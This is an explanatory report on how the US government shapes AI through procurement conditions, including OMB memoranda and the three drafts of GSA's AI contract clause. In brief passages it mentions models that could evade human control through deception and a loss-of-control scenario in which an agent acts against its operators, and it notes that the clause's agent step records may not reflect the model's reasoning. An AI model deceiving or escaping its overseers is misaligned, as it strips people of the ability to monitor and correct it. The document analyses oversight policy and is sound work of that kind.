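# Governing AI through government purchasing power rather than statute

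## How a government purchase becomes a rule

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by governments. The US federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and suppliers must meet certain requirements, called procurement conditions, to win or keep them. For example, Army boots must be American-made and cloud services must pass a security review. American officials have used such conditions for more than a century, often for goals that had little to do with the purchase, such as shorter working days or equal treatment in hiring.

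The federal government has only recently applied purchasing conditions to AI. Since 2024, the White House has told agencies in memoranda what to ask of AI suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts through which other agencies buy, has written a clause for language models, and the Defense Department has negotiated terms with AI companies one at a time. As a customer, the government has sought much of what it might have required by law. A company must obey a statute whether or not it sells to the government, but it can avoid a procurement condition by passing up the sale. This difference matters most for companies that can do without the business.

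### The ladder of instruments

A statute is the slowest way to set a condition and the hardest to undo. Congress passes it and the president signs it, which takes months at best and often years, and only a later Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down. Congress can use a statute to regulate anyone within its constitutional reach or only to set a buying rule, and the two are easy to confuse. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from buying certain Chinese telecommunications equipment and from contracting with companies that use it. The ban is as hard to repeal as any other law, but it does not stop a company with no federal contracts from installing Huawei equipment.

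An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can sign one at any time, and a successor can revoke it just as quickly. The order binds agencies directly, but it binds suppliers only once an agency writes it into contract terms. Presidents also need statutory authority to use purchasing this way, and courts have enforced that limit against more than one administration.

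The detail usually comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its director issues a memorandum telling agencies how to buy or use something. The memorandum takes weeks or months to draft, requires no public comment, and again binds only agencies. A new director can replace it. The Biden administration's memorandum on buying AI, issued in autumn 2024, lasted about six months before the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025.

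A condition normally has to enter the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, before it appears in contracts across the government. The FAR Council, made up of OMB's procurement office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA, publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then publishes a final one. This commonly takes more than a year and can take far longer. The Council issued interim rules for Section 889 in 2019 and 2020, and it was proposing to revise them again in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). A FAR clause binds whoever signs a contract containing it, at nearly any agency, and removing it from the FAR requires another rulemaking.

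An agency can issue a class deviation to depart from its procurement regulations for a whole class of contracts without first completing a formal rulemaking. One official can sign it, and at GSA that official is Jeffrey Koses, the senior procurement executive. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, Koses (2026) told GSA's buyers that they could use the new text immediately and had to use it by set dates. Each deviation stays in force until GSA writes it into the regulation or rescinds it, which takes only another memorandum. A deviation binds GSA's staff directly and suppliers through the contracts they sign.

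In the end, the supplier sees a clause, a numbered block of text that the contracting officer (the official with authority to sign for the government) puts into the contract. Agencies keep their own clauses in supplements to the FAR and can adopt them by rulemaking or by deviation. GSA published a first draft of its AI clause in March 2026. In June it asked for comments on a new draft but had not yet decided between a deviation and a formal rulemaking. It chose to start with the deviation, which took effect on October 19, a little over seven months after the first draft. A formal rulemaking is to follow, but Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found no dates for it.

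The last mechanism is the individually negotiated agreement. An agency and a company can negotiate special terms within an ordinary contract, or they can work outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and sign an "other transaction", a federal agreement whose terms are largely open to negotiation. Congress has authorized certain agencies to sign other transactions, mainly for research and prototypes. The Defense Department signed one with OpenAI in June 2025, worth up to $200 million. The parties can reach a negotiated agreement in weeks. It binds only them, and they can amend it whenever both agree.

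### The overhaul of 2025–26

Class deviations, once a technical device for unusual cases, became the ordinary way of changing federal contracts in 2025. That year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, "Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement", and set out to shrink the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The order gave officials 180 days, until October 13, 2025, to amend the FAR. They were unlikely to complete twelve full rulemakings in that time, so the FAR Council split the work into two phases, as Wiley Rein's guide *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* describes. It first posted model text part by part, and agencies were to adopt each part by class deviation within 30 days. Formal rules would follow.

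Almost every agency adopted the new text. Bradley's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53* replaced fourteen earlier Commerce Department memoranda with a single deviation covering all the revised parts. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1* switched military buyers to the new Part 1 on February 1, 2026. The Council did not publish its first formal proposals until June 23, 2026, thirteen months after Commerce adopted the first part of the new text and about five months after Commerce adopted most of the rest. By late September, the Council had issued eight of the twelve proposed rules, each with 30 days for comment, and had given no date for the final versions, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

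By February 2026, both Commerce and the Defense Department, the government's largest buyer, were working from new text that the Council had not yet put through formal public comment. OMB (2026) calls the deviations temporary and says the rulemaking will make them part of the FAR, which may well happen. In the meantime, agencies have learned that they can rewrite their contract terms first and hold the formal proceedings later, which is how GSA's AI clause came about. The new text Bradley describes provides some check by requiring an agency to get the Council's approval for a class deviation from the FAR, unless the agency is carrying out an order or statute directed at it.

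### After the signature

Once both sides sign the contract, the condition becomes a promise. If the vendor breaks it, the government has mostly the same remedies as a private customer, plus a few that private customers lack.

The main contractor is often a reseller or an integrator, with the AI developer further down the supply chain. A flow-down requirement obliges the main contractor to impose the clause on its subcontractors, and the clause's wording determines how far down it applies. As *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out, GSA's June text covered the entire supply chain of a language model, including developers "who may not be party to the prime contract". The October text covers only subcontractors that handle government data.

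Conditions can also change during a contract's life. Many federal contracts let the contracting officer order changes within the general scope of the work and settle the price afterwards. If the two sides cannot agree on a price, the officer may set it alone, and the supplier can then dispute it. Agencies usually buy software as a commercial product, and the standard terms for those purchases have long required both parties to agree to changes in writing. GSA's rules let contracting officers add a new clause to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the supplier gets something in return. Agencies can therefore add a new AI condition to new contracts quickly, but they add it to existing ones through negotiation.

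The government can end a contract more easily than most customers can. It can terminate for convenience, meaning for its own reasons, even if the supplier has not breached the contract. It then pays for the work done and reasonable closing costs, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would give suppliers 90 days to submit their settlement claims, down from a year. If the supplier breaches the contract, the government can terminate for cause. The supplier may then owe damages, including the extra cost of buying a replacement, and the termination goes into the performance records that other agencies consult. Some contracts limit this liability. GSA's AI clause, for example, caps what a supplier owes for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

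A large AI company can bear losing one contract, but debarment shuts it out of new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. Suspension does the same while an investigation runs. Performance failures that persist, or recur across contracts, can be enough to open a case. At GSA, the company has 30 days to answer a proposed debarment and can ask to argue its case in person. If it raises a genuine dispute over important facts, an official hears witnesses, allows cross-examination and decides which version is more likely true. Contracting officers must not bypass this process by repeatedly finding a company unfit on the same evidence.

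Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a supplier that thinks the government has misread or broken an ordinary contract submits a claim to the contracting officer, who issues a written decision. The supplier can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. It generally has to keep performing the contract while the claim is pending. When the government wants money from the supplier, it must also start with a contracting officer's decision. Other transaction agreements mostly fall outside this system, and their disputes follow the procedure the parties agreed to.

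The remedy contractors' lawyers worry about most is the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute aimed at suppliers who cheated the government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lying. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the recovery, so enforcement does not depend on an agency's willingness to accuse its own supplier.

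Under the False Claims Act, a broken promise about AI could become fraud as well as a breach of contract. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an invoice can be fraudulent without an outright lie if it makes specific representations about the product and the supplier conceals its breach of a requirement that is material to the government's decision to pay. Materiality is a demanding standard. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, the supplier has a good argument that the requirement was never material. Vague duties are also hard to enforce this way, because it is easier to prove that a company hid a missed deadline than that it failed to make "reasonable efforts" toward an accurate model.

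### One duty, seven ways

Suppose the government wants AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is familiar in federal contracting, and the FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would make it standard across a range of security clauses.

| How the government creates the duty | A developer that sells to the government | A developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Statute regulating developers | Must report, for every system the statute covers | Must report on the same terms |
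| Statute on federal purchasing | Must report once the duty is in its contracts | Owes nothing |
| Executive order | Owes nothing until agencies act on it | Owes nothing |
| OMB memorandum | Owes nothing until agencies act on it | Owes nothing |
| FAR rule | Must report under contracts containing the clause, at nearly any agency | Owes nothing, unless a contractor passes the clause down to it |
| Class deviation adding an agency clause | Must report under that agency's contracts containing the clause | Owes nothing, unless a contractor passes the clause down to it |
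| Negotiated agreement | Must do whatever it agreed to | Owes nothing |

In cybersecurity, Congress has come close to what the first row describes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gave operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report serious cyber incidents, whether or not they had federal contracts. But it left the details to a rulemaking that the responsible agency had still not finished three years later.

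A contract clause is quicker to write than a statute. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of the AI clause, required suppliers to report "any confirmed or suspected incident" within 72 hours of discovering it, give daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause gives a contractor 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself.

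The two deadlines match, but the duties differ from what most people would mean by reporting AI incidents. The March draft borrowed its definition of an incident from federal information-security law, which covers threats to information and computer systems. A chatbot that coached a private customer through a crime would not obviously count. A material violation of a contract clause, by definition, occurs in work for the government, whereas a statute could cover a developer's whole business. A contract condition could be equally broad, but the supplier would have to accept it, and the agency would have to explain why it was paying for it.

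A developer's model can end up in government use even if the developer sells nothing to the government. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for the conduct of any company whose AI it used, whether or not that company was a subcontractor. Under the October text, the developer's duties depend on whether it handles government data. If a reseller sends an agency's prompts to the developer's own servers, the developer meets the clause's definition of a subcontractor and can expect its contract with the reseller to include the reporting duty. If the contractor downloads a model that the developer has published for anyone to use and runs it on its own machines, the developer never handles the data and doesn't have to report to anyone.

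### Durability, reversibility and legitimacy

Three measures help compare these instruments. Durability is how long a rule stays in force and is followed. Reversibility is how easily a later government can remove it. Legitimacy is whether the rule-maker had the legal authority to make the rule and used a fair and public process.

Durability and reversibility are roughly opposites at the top and bottom of the ladder, but a condition that one official could cancel tomorrow may last for decades because nobody objects to it, and a statute can go unenforced. Executive Order 14275 called for FAR requirements without a basis in statute to expire after five years. The FAR Council has proposed a milder approach, in which it would review clauses periodically and each would stay in the FAR until a rulemaking removed it. Even then, the clause would remain in contracts already signed until the parties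 modified them, so the government could keep benefiting from it for years. The Council could also publish a notice that the government would no longer enforce the clause, even if it remained in thousands of contracts.

Legitimacy is harder to judge from the type of instrument. GSA released the first draft of its AI clause through the process for updating its standing contracts, and Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the feedback period "a very short window". GSA later received more than 75 comments on the June draft and changed the text substantially in response, which is more than some formal rulemakings achieve. The legal basis is less secure. A federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, generally requires an agency to publish a procurement policy for comment before it takes effect if the policy has a significant effect beyond the agency's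 internal operating procedures or a significant cost for contractors, with an exception for urgent circumstances. Koses describes GSA's acquisition regulation as having "a significant effect beyond the internal operating procedures of GSA". In the same memorandum, he promises the full notice-and-comment process only after the changes take effect.

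## What federal AI contracts require, and how suppliers changed the terms

The terms of a federal AI contract usually come from a memorandum by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB has issued five that matter to AI suppliers, two under President Biden and three under President Trump. It numbers them by fiscal year, so M-24-10 is from fiscal 2024. The General Services Administration (GSA) later turned some of the memos' instructions into a contract clause, and suppliers had two chances to get that clause changed before it took effect.

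### The White House memoranda

M-24-10, issued in March 2024, dealt mainly with how agencies use AI. It set requirements for "rights-impacting" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit, and "safety-impacting" systems, such as those that help run a power grid. Agencies had to assess each system's likely harms, test it under realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. An agency that had not done this by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The memorandum imposed no direct duties on suppliers, but agencies could hardly do the assessments without information from them.

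M-24-10 also encouraged, but did not require, agencies to put risk-management terms into contracts for generative AI, especially for "dual-use foundation models". Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used that phrase for powerful general-purpose models that could, for instance, evade human control through deception or help a novice make a biological weapon. Agencies could ask the supplier for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The memorandum listed unsafe and deceptive outputs among the things to test for.

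M-24-18, issued that autumn, turned the same concerns into buying rules. An agency buying a rights-impacting or safety-impacting system was to use the contract to secure the information it needed for its assessments, the right to keep testing the system, and notice of serious incidents. The memorandum also urged agencies to keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. It covered solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, but OMB replaced it eleven days later, so few contracts can have followed it.

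The Trump administration issued its replacements, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI". It kept the requirements for testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight, but cut most of the earlier provisions on discrimination. Under M-25-22, contracts must bar suppliers from training publicly available models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also negotiate terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier, and they are to favor American AI. The new memos dropped the earlier advice on dual-use foundation models.

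*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued in December 2025 by OMB's director, Vought (2025), concerns the content of models' answers. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and restates for agencies the order's two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a developer can keep a slant if it discloses it.

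An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints about biased outputs, and a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the product. Large developers already publish most of this. The agency can also ask about training methods, built-in instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with the regulations of any government other than the federal one, which would include California's laws as well as Europe's. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

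Little paperwork is required, but Vought told agencies to mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which would help anyone who later brought a False Claims Act case over a broken promise.

The memorandum has wide exemptions. It exempts national security systems, which include weapons, command and intelligence systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source license, but they should check those models before use. The memorandum also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration, and models that an agency examines because their provider is under investigation. Where the memorandum does apply, it leaves room for judgment. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for example, Vought expects truth-seeking to matter more than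 neutrality. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

Agencies are to add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. They had until March 11, 2026, to rewrite their buying policies.

### GSA's clause in three versions

GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 five days before that deadline. The draft went well beyond M-26-04. It drew on M-25-22 for its rules on data and American AI, added a license that neither memorandum required, and covered AI that a contractor merely used to do the work. GSA kept the clause number in the June draft but changed the title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding data within language models. It published the final version in late September.

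| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force from October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities, including AI the contractor uses to do the work | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases of language models and products built around them; a contractor's internal tools normally exempt |
| License | Irrevocable, for "any lawful Government purpose" | Narrower, without that phrase | No report of the phrase's return |
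| Refusals under supplier policy | Banned | License paragraph, which held the ban, rewritten | No report of a ban |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening of foreign ownership by risk | Limits remain, but need not flow down for fully open models or open-source components |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept and explained further | Principles mostly gone; "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
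| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Rewritten, with a definition of "material change" | Within 7 days of identifying a material change |
| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks; supplier must provide tools | Kept | Kept; supplier must make best efforts to provide tools |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
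| Flow-down | Main contractor answers for every AI provider | To four kinds of company, defined by role | To subcontractors that handle government data |
| Liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, with written notice and a chance to fix the breach before termination | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The most contentious terms in the March draft were in the license. The government would have received the right to use the AI system for any lawful purpose, and the system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A language model can refuse a request because its developer trained it to, or because the developer runs separate instructions and filters that block certain requests. GSA wrote that the ban did not require retraining a model or altering its weights. The ban therefore covered the separate instructions and filters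 but not trained refusals. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) pointed out that the ban would limit any of these added guardrails that went beyond what the law requires. For example, a supplier would have had difficulty defending a filter against writing malicious code if it could cite only its own policy.

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argues that the ban turned the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" in one dispute into a standard term for every AI vendor. That is mostly right, but the March draft let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the paragraphs on the license, privacy, portability and model changes, though not the political ones on American AI and ideological neutrality. A supplier with enough bargaining power could therefore have kept its filters if the agency agreed.

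GSA's version of neutrality was also stricter than OMB's. It left out the exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, so a developer that published its model's instructions could have met OMB's standard and still broken GSA's clause. The draft specified a charge for only one kind of breach, a violation of the Unbiased AI Principles. If the government terminated a contract for that reason, the supplier would pay the reasonable costs of decommissioning the system. The clause set no such charge for leaking data, though the ordinary remedies for breach would have applied.

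Another provision would have let the government add requirements after a supplier signed. On request, the supplier would have had to make commercial efforts to implement, "to the maximum extent possible", any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract.

### The suppliers' case

Suppliers argued first that the government was giving up the main benefit of buying commercial software. An agency that buys the same product as banks and hospitals gets software that other customers have already paid to develop and helped to debug. Federal rules therefore direct agencies to accept a software company's standard license where it is consistent with federal law. Wiley Rein's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* explains that GSA's standing contracts usually incorporate that license, along with a standard clause that deals with any conflicts with federal law. The March draft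 mentioned the supplier's license only to override it. Sheppard Mullin and Baker Botts both saw this as a break with about a decade of effort by GSA to work with commercial software terms.

Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* (2026) argued that the March draft would lead suppliers to build costly "government-only" versions of their products. Developers run one service for many customers and update it for all of them at once. Under the draft, the government would have owned every customization made for it, including configurations, and the supplier could not have reused that work elsewhere. Human reviewers could have seen government data only when strictly necessary, with each access logged where the government could see it. The filters might have had to differ from those on the commercial service. Read literally, the ban on foreign components could have excluded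 a product because of one piece of code written abroad. A separate version needs its own testing, monitoring and updates, and far fewer customers share the cost. Agencies could also wait longer for new models.

A large developer can maintain a separate government version of its AI services, as Microsoft and OpenAI were both doing before GSA drafted the clause. Smaller companies are less likely to do so. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, predicted that fewer vendors would be willing to sell to the government and that prices would rise as competition fell. Its members also objected to the clause's scope, because a contractor that used a commercial tool with some AI in it to help write a report might have had to apply the whole clause to that tool.

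The third argument, and the hardest to answer, concerned responsibility. Baker Botts used the example of a small reseller, which the March draft would have made answerable for the companies behind the AI it sold. Such a reseller might sell an agency subscriptions to a famous developer's chatbot, but it has no say in how the model is trained and probably cannot get the developer to sign anything. Letson and colleagues described how the June draft tried to solve this by sorting the supply chain into four roles (developers, service providers, integrators and operators) and giving each its own duties to pass down. This helped when companies had contracts with one another, but not when a contractor used a model that anyone can download, whose developer may not know that the contractor exists.

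Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's external affairs chief, proposed instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." If the clause is meant to protect government data, it need only bind the companies that hold that data. A developer that has published its model and never receives an agency's prompts has no government data to leak. Making that developer responsible adds no protection, and if it declines to sign, the agency loses a model it could have run safely on its own machines. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly argued that contractors cannot answer for models they do not control.

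The companies making these arguments have money at stake, but their argument about responsibility still holds, at least for data. It is weaker for duties that concern the model itself, because only the developer knows how it trained the model or what its tests found, and a rule that applies to whoever handles the data will often not cover the developer. The forecasts of higher prices and fewer bidders are plausible, but the clause has applied for less than seven weeks, which is too short to test them.

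Private buyers would not ask for GSA's terms on ideology, but Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private companies to copy several of the other terms. GSA's clause asks the contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the agency at least 30 days with a new major version of a model, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. Developers sometimes give more notice. Zava cites Anthropic, which told customers on September 30 that it would retire a Claude Sonnet model on November 30, and recommended a successor.

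### What moved and what did not

GSA first gave way on the license, dropping "any lawful purpose" from the June draft, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license, the protection of contractors' intellectual property, and the move from a flat ban on foreign AI to screening by risk. The draft also let suppliers withhold trade secrets from the documents they had to hand over and capped decommissioning costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also required the government to give written notice and time to fix the problem before terminating for cause. The executive order on "woke AI" had called for a reasonable period to cure,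 but the March draft had left it out.

Will's report on the October text mentions neither the license for any lawful purpose nor a ban on refusals. The return of either would have been news, so both were probably left out. The final clause still overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, but without the March license, it contains much less that a supplier's usage policy could conflict with.

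Between June and October, GSA accepted the suppliers' position on responsibility, almost in Nvidia's words. It deleted the definitions of the four roles and tied the flow-down to the handling of government data. The main contractor must make "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists what counts as proof of compliance: the flow-down terms themselves, records of the contractor's checks, and attestations from subcontractors. Much of this is self-attestation, a supplier's own statement that it meets the requirement. The Coalition also got most of what it wanted on scope. The clause now applies when the government is buying AI, and it excludes a contractor's internal tools unless the agency gets access to them or the contracting officer says otherwise.

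One change came from Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University. She proposed a test for deciding which records about the government's use of AI deserve protection. Its criteria, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*, are whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from many records together even if no single record reveals it. The final clause defines "government usage context" using nearly the same criteria. A log showing that an agency had suddenly asked hundreds of questions about one country's ports would presumably qualify, even if no single question was revealing.

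The retreat on ideology had broader support. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, highlighted the Unbiased AI Principles among the industry's complaints. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked for clearer neutrality terms. Four civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the principles in a joint letter. GSA then removed most references to the principles and the ban on partisan judgments. The contractor must instead use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the changes, which she thought showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

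The victory is limited because GSA could not repeal the executive order. M-26-04 still requires every agency to include terms on the Unbiased AI Principles in its orders for language models, so an agency buying through GSA may have to add what GSA took out. The clause also still lets the government request documents and testing methods tied to the principles, and test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it does not define. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, worried that officials could use it to declare some content ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the remaining text left "a little bit of room" for political pressure, but much less than the earlier drafts had.

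GSA refused other changes and made some terms stricter. Palantir wanted it to withdraw the rule, and BSA, a software industry association, wanted a wider exception for commercial products. The June draft had exempted some AI embedded in common commercial products (PilieroMazza, 2026), but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. PSC had asked for a phased introduction. GSA allowed three weeks before the clause became mandatory in new contracts, and planned to add it to its standing contracts in a November update. The final clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas both drafts had tied suspension to unresolved performance issues.

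The resulting terms on foreign AI favor "fully open" models, which few companies sell. Main contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down for these models, whose developers publish the weights, the code and the training data. Most well-known downloadable models are only "open-weight", meaning their developers publish the weights but not the training data, and the exception does not cover them. GSA's distinction has some logic, since outsiders can inspect a fully open model for tampering much more thoroughly. But if a contractor wants to use an open-weight model whose developer it has never dealt with, the general flow-down does not reach that developer, and the contractor has to satisfy itself about the model's origins.

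Suppliers were more successful when they could show that a duty was impossible to perform or had little to do with protecting data than when they simply wanted the clause to require less. GSA could have made these changes without accepting their reasoning, because losing Microsoft or Nvidia as a supplier would have been a serious problem.

### Data, politics and safety

Most of the final clause is about data. Hosting, support and security companies may access government data only as far as the contract requires. The clause also protects the data that government use leaves behind. Zava notes that when the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the data and anything built from it, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and document the deletion in writing. Nearly every duty that flows down to companies other than the main contractor applies because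 they handle government data.

Only three political requirements remain: efforts toward accuracy and objectivity, documents on request, and testing for ideological content. The first is a quality requirement that almost any customer would want. An official would need to use the other two to pressure a vendor over its model's opinions.

A few provisions address safety. Within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioral constraints, the contractor must tell the government what changed, why, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. The government may include safety in its own automated tests of the product and stop using the product if it is dissatisfied with the results. The trial period for new models gives it time to run those tests. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, the contractor must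 summarize the steps the agent took and the sources it consulted, to the extent that the system records them.

These rights are useful to a customer but offer little protection against what advanced AI might do. The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the weaker model may already be in use when the warning arrives. The duty also concerns safeguards and performance. If a new version became far better at breaking into computer networks while its guardrails stayed the same, the contractor would not have to report it.

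None of the clause's known terms deals with dangerous capabilities directly. The March draft, the most demanding of the three toward suppliers, contained no test for help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, no limit on how capable a model could be, and no duty to protect model weights from theft. The accounts of the final text by Wiley Rein, Will and Zava don't describe any such terms either. The record of an agent's steps is the term most relevant to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. That record could help an agency notice an agent doing something it should not, but the clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Suspending the model in one agency would also leave it running everywhere else.

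Agencies may still receive some information about dangerous capabilities, because M-26-04 requires them to request a model, system or data card, and leading developers often report their own tests for such capabilities in these cards. The memorandum gives no instructions for using those results. It also lists red-teaming among the extra information an agency may request, but for catching bias rather than the unsafe and deceptive outputs for which OMB suggested it in 2024.

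## The case for purchasing as the best available tool

Many supporters of procurement conditions think that an agency makes policy whenever it buys an AI system, whether it means to or not. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, two Berkeley scholars, made this argument in "Procurement as Policy" (2019). Software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, for example, has to strike some balance between accusing honest people and missing dishonest ones. An agency that set this balance in a regulation would usually have to give reasons and take public comments. If it buys the software ready-made, the vendor's engineers may set the balance without anyone at the agency realizing there was a choice to make. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking by bringing in experts, giving public reasons and choosing systems whose results officials can question.

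In 2013 Michigan bought a system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud over the next two years. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, point out that the contract had no meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits. Neither did the contract for the replacement system, which is projected to cost about $78 million over ten years. An audit would have helped only if someone at the agency had read and acted on it, but the original contract gave the agency no clear right to one.

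### What a buyer can do without a legislature

Agencies already have the authority to decide what they buy, so they can use purchasing to govern AI without waiting for a new law. Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese argued in "Procurement as AI Governance" (2021) that contracts could provide much of the governance of public-sector AI while legislation was still scarce. Kim and Kesari propose three changes they think states can make now: adopt standard clauses based on the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, review risky purchases more closely than routine ones, and require vendors to complete a fact sheet to win or renew a contract.

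San José already works much like this. When a department wants to buy an AI system, the city's Digital Privacy Office first judges how risky it is and approves low-risk requests without further review. For a high-risk system, the office assesses the likely impact and has the vendor fill in a fact sheet on the model's training data, its performance and how the vendor will update it. Cybersecurity and privacy staff then review the answers. The office has no budget line of its own, which supports Kim and Kesari's claim that other governments could copy the process cheaply. However, few cities have San José's supply of technical staff.

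A buyer can also demand information that a regulator would need legal powers to get. In "Acquiring Ethical AI" (2021), the law professor David Rubenstein described procurement as a checkpoint where officials and vendors have to face awkward questions before the government commits. If the answers count toward winning the contract, vendors also have a reason to build products for which they can give good answers. Ben Dor and Coglianese added that a contract can settle in advance what the vendor must disclose, so that the vendor can't later withhold it as a trade secret. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency buying translation software that asked a bidder how accurate its product was. The agency needed the figure to compare bids, but the bidder replied that it was proprietary.

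Agencies get more information from developers when they can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere. An agency buying translation software can turn to another bidder, but an agency that wants one of the most capable models has fewer alternatives, and the developer may be able to refuse to answer its questions. The case for purchasing is therefore weakest for the developers whose safety matters most.

Supporters also value how quickly buyers can revise their terms as the technology changes. In 2025, California changed its standard terms to make bidders and contractors responsible for telling agencies about generative AI, according to the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025). Under the state's guidance on *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology*, a contractor that adds or modifies generative AI after winning a contract must now report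 it, and the agency's chief information officer must assess the risk before the change goes ahead. This is stricter on timing than GSA's clause, which allows notice after the change.

Officials can drop a requirement just as quickly. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* retired the state's reporting form and fact sheet for generative AI, a year before Kim and Kesari proposed that every state adopt one. New terms also have little effect on contracts already signed. State AI contracts in a 2023 dataset from the Electronic Privacy Information Center lasted seven years on average, and Kim and Kesari concede that the chance to negotiate mostly ends at signing. They suggest shorter contracts that the state renews only if the system passes its tests.

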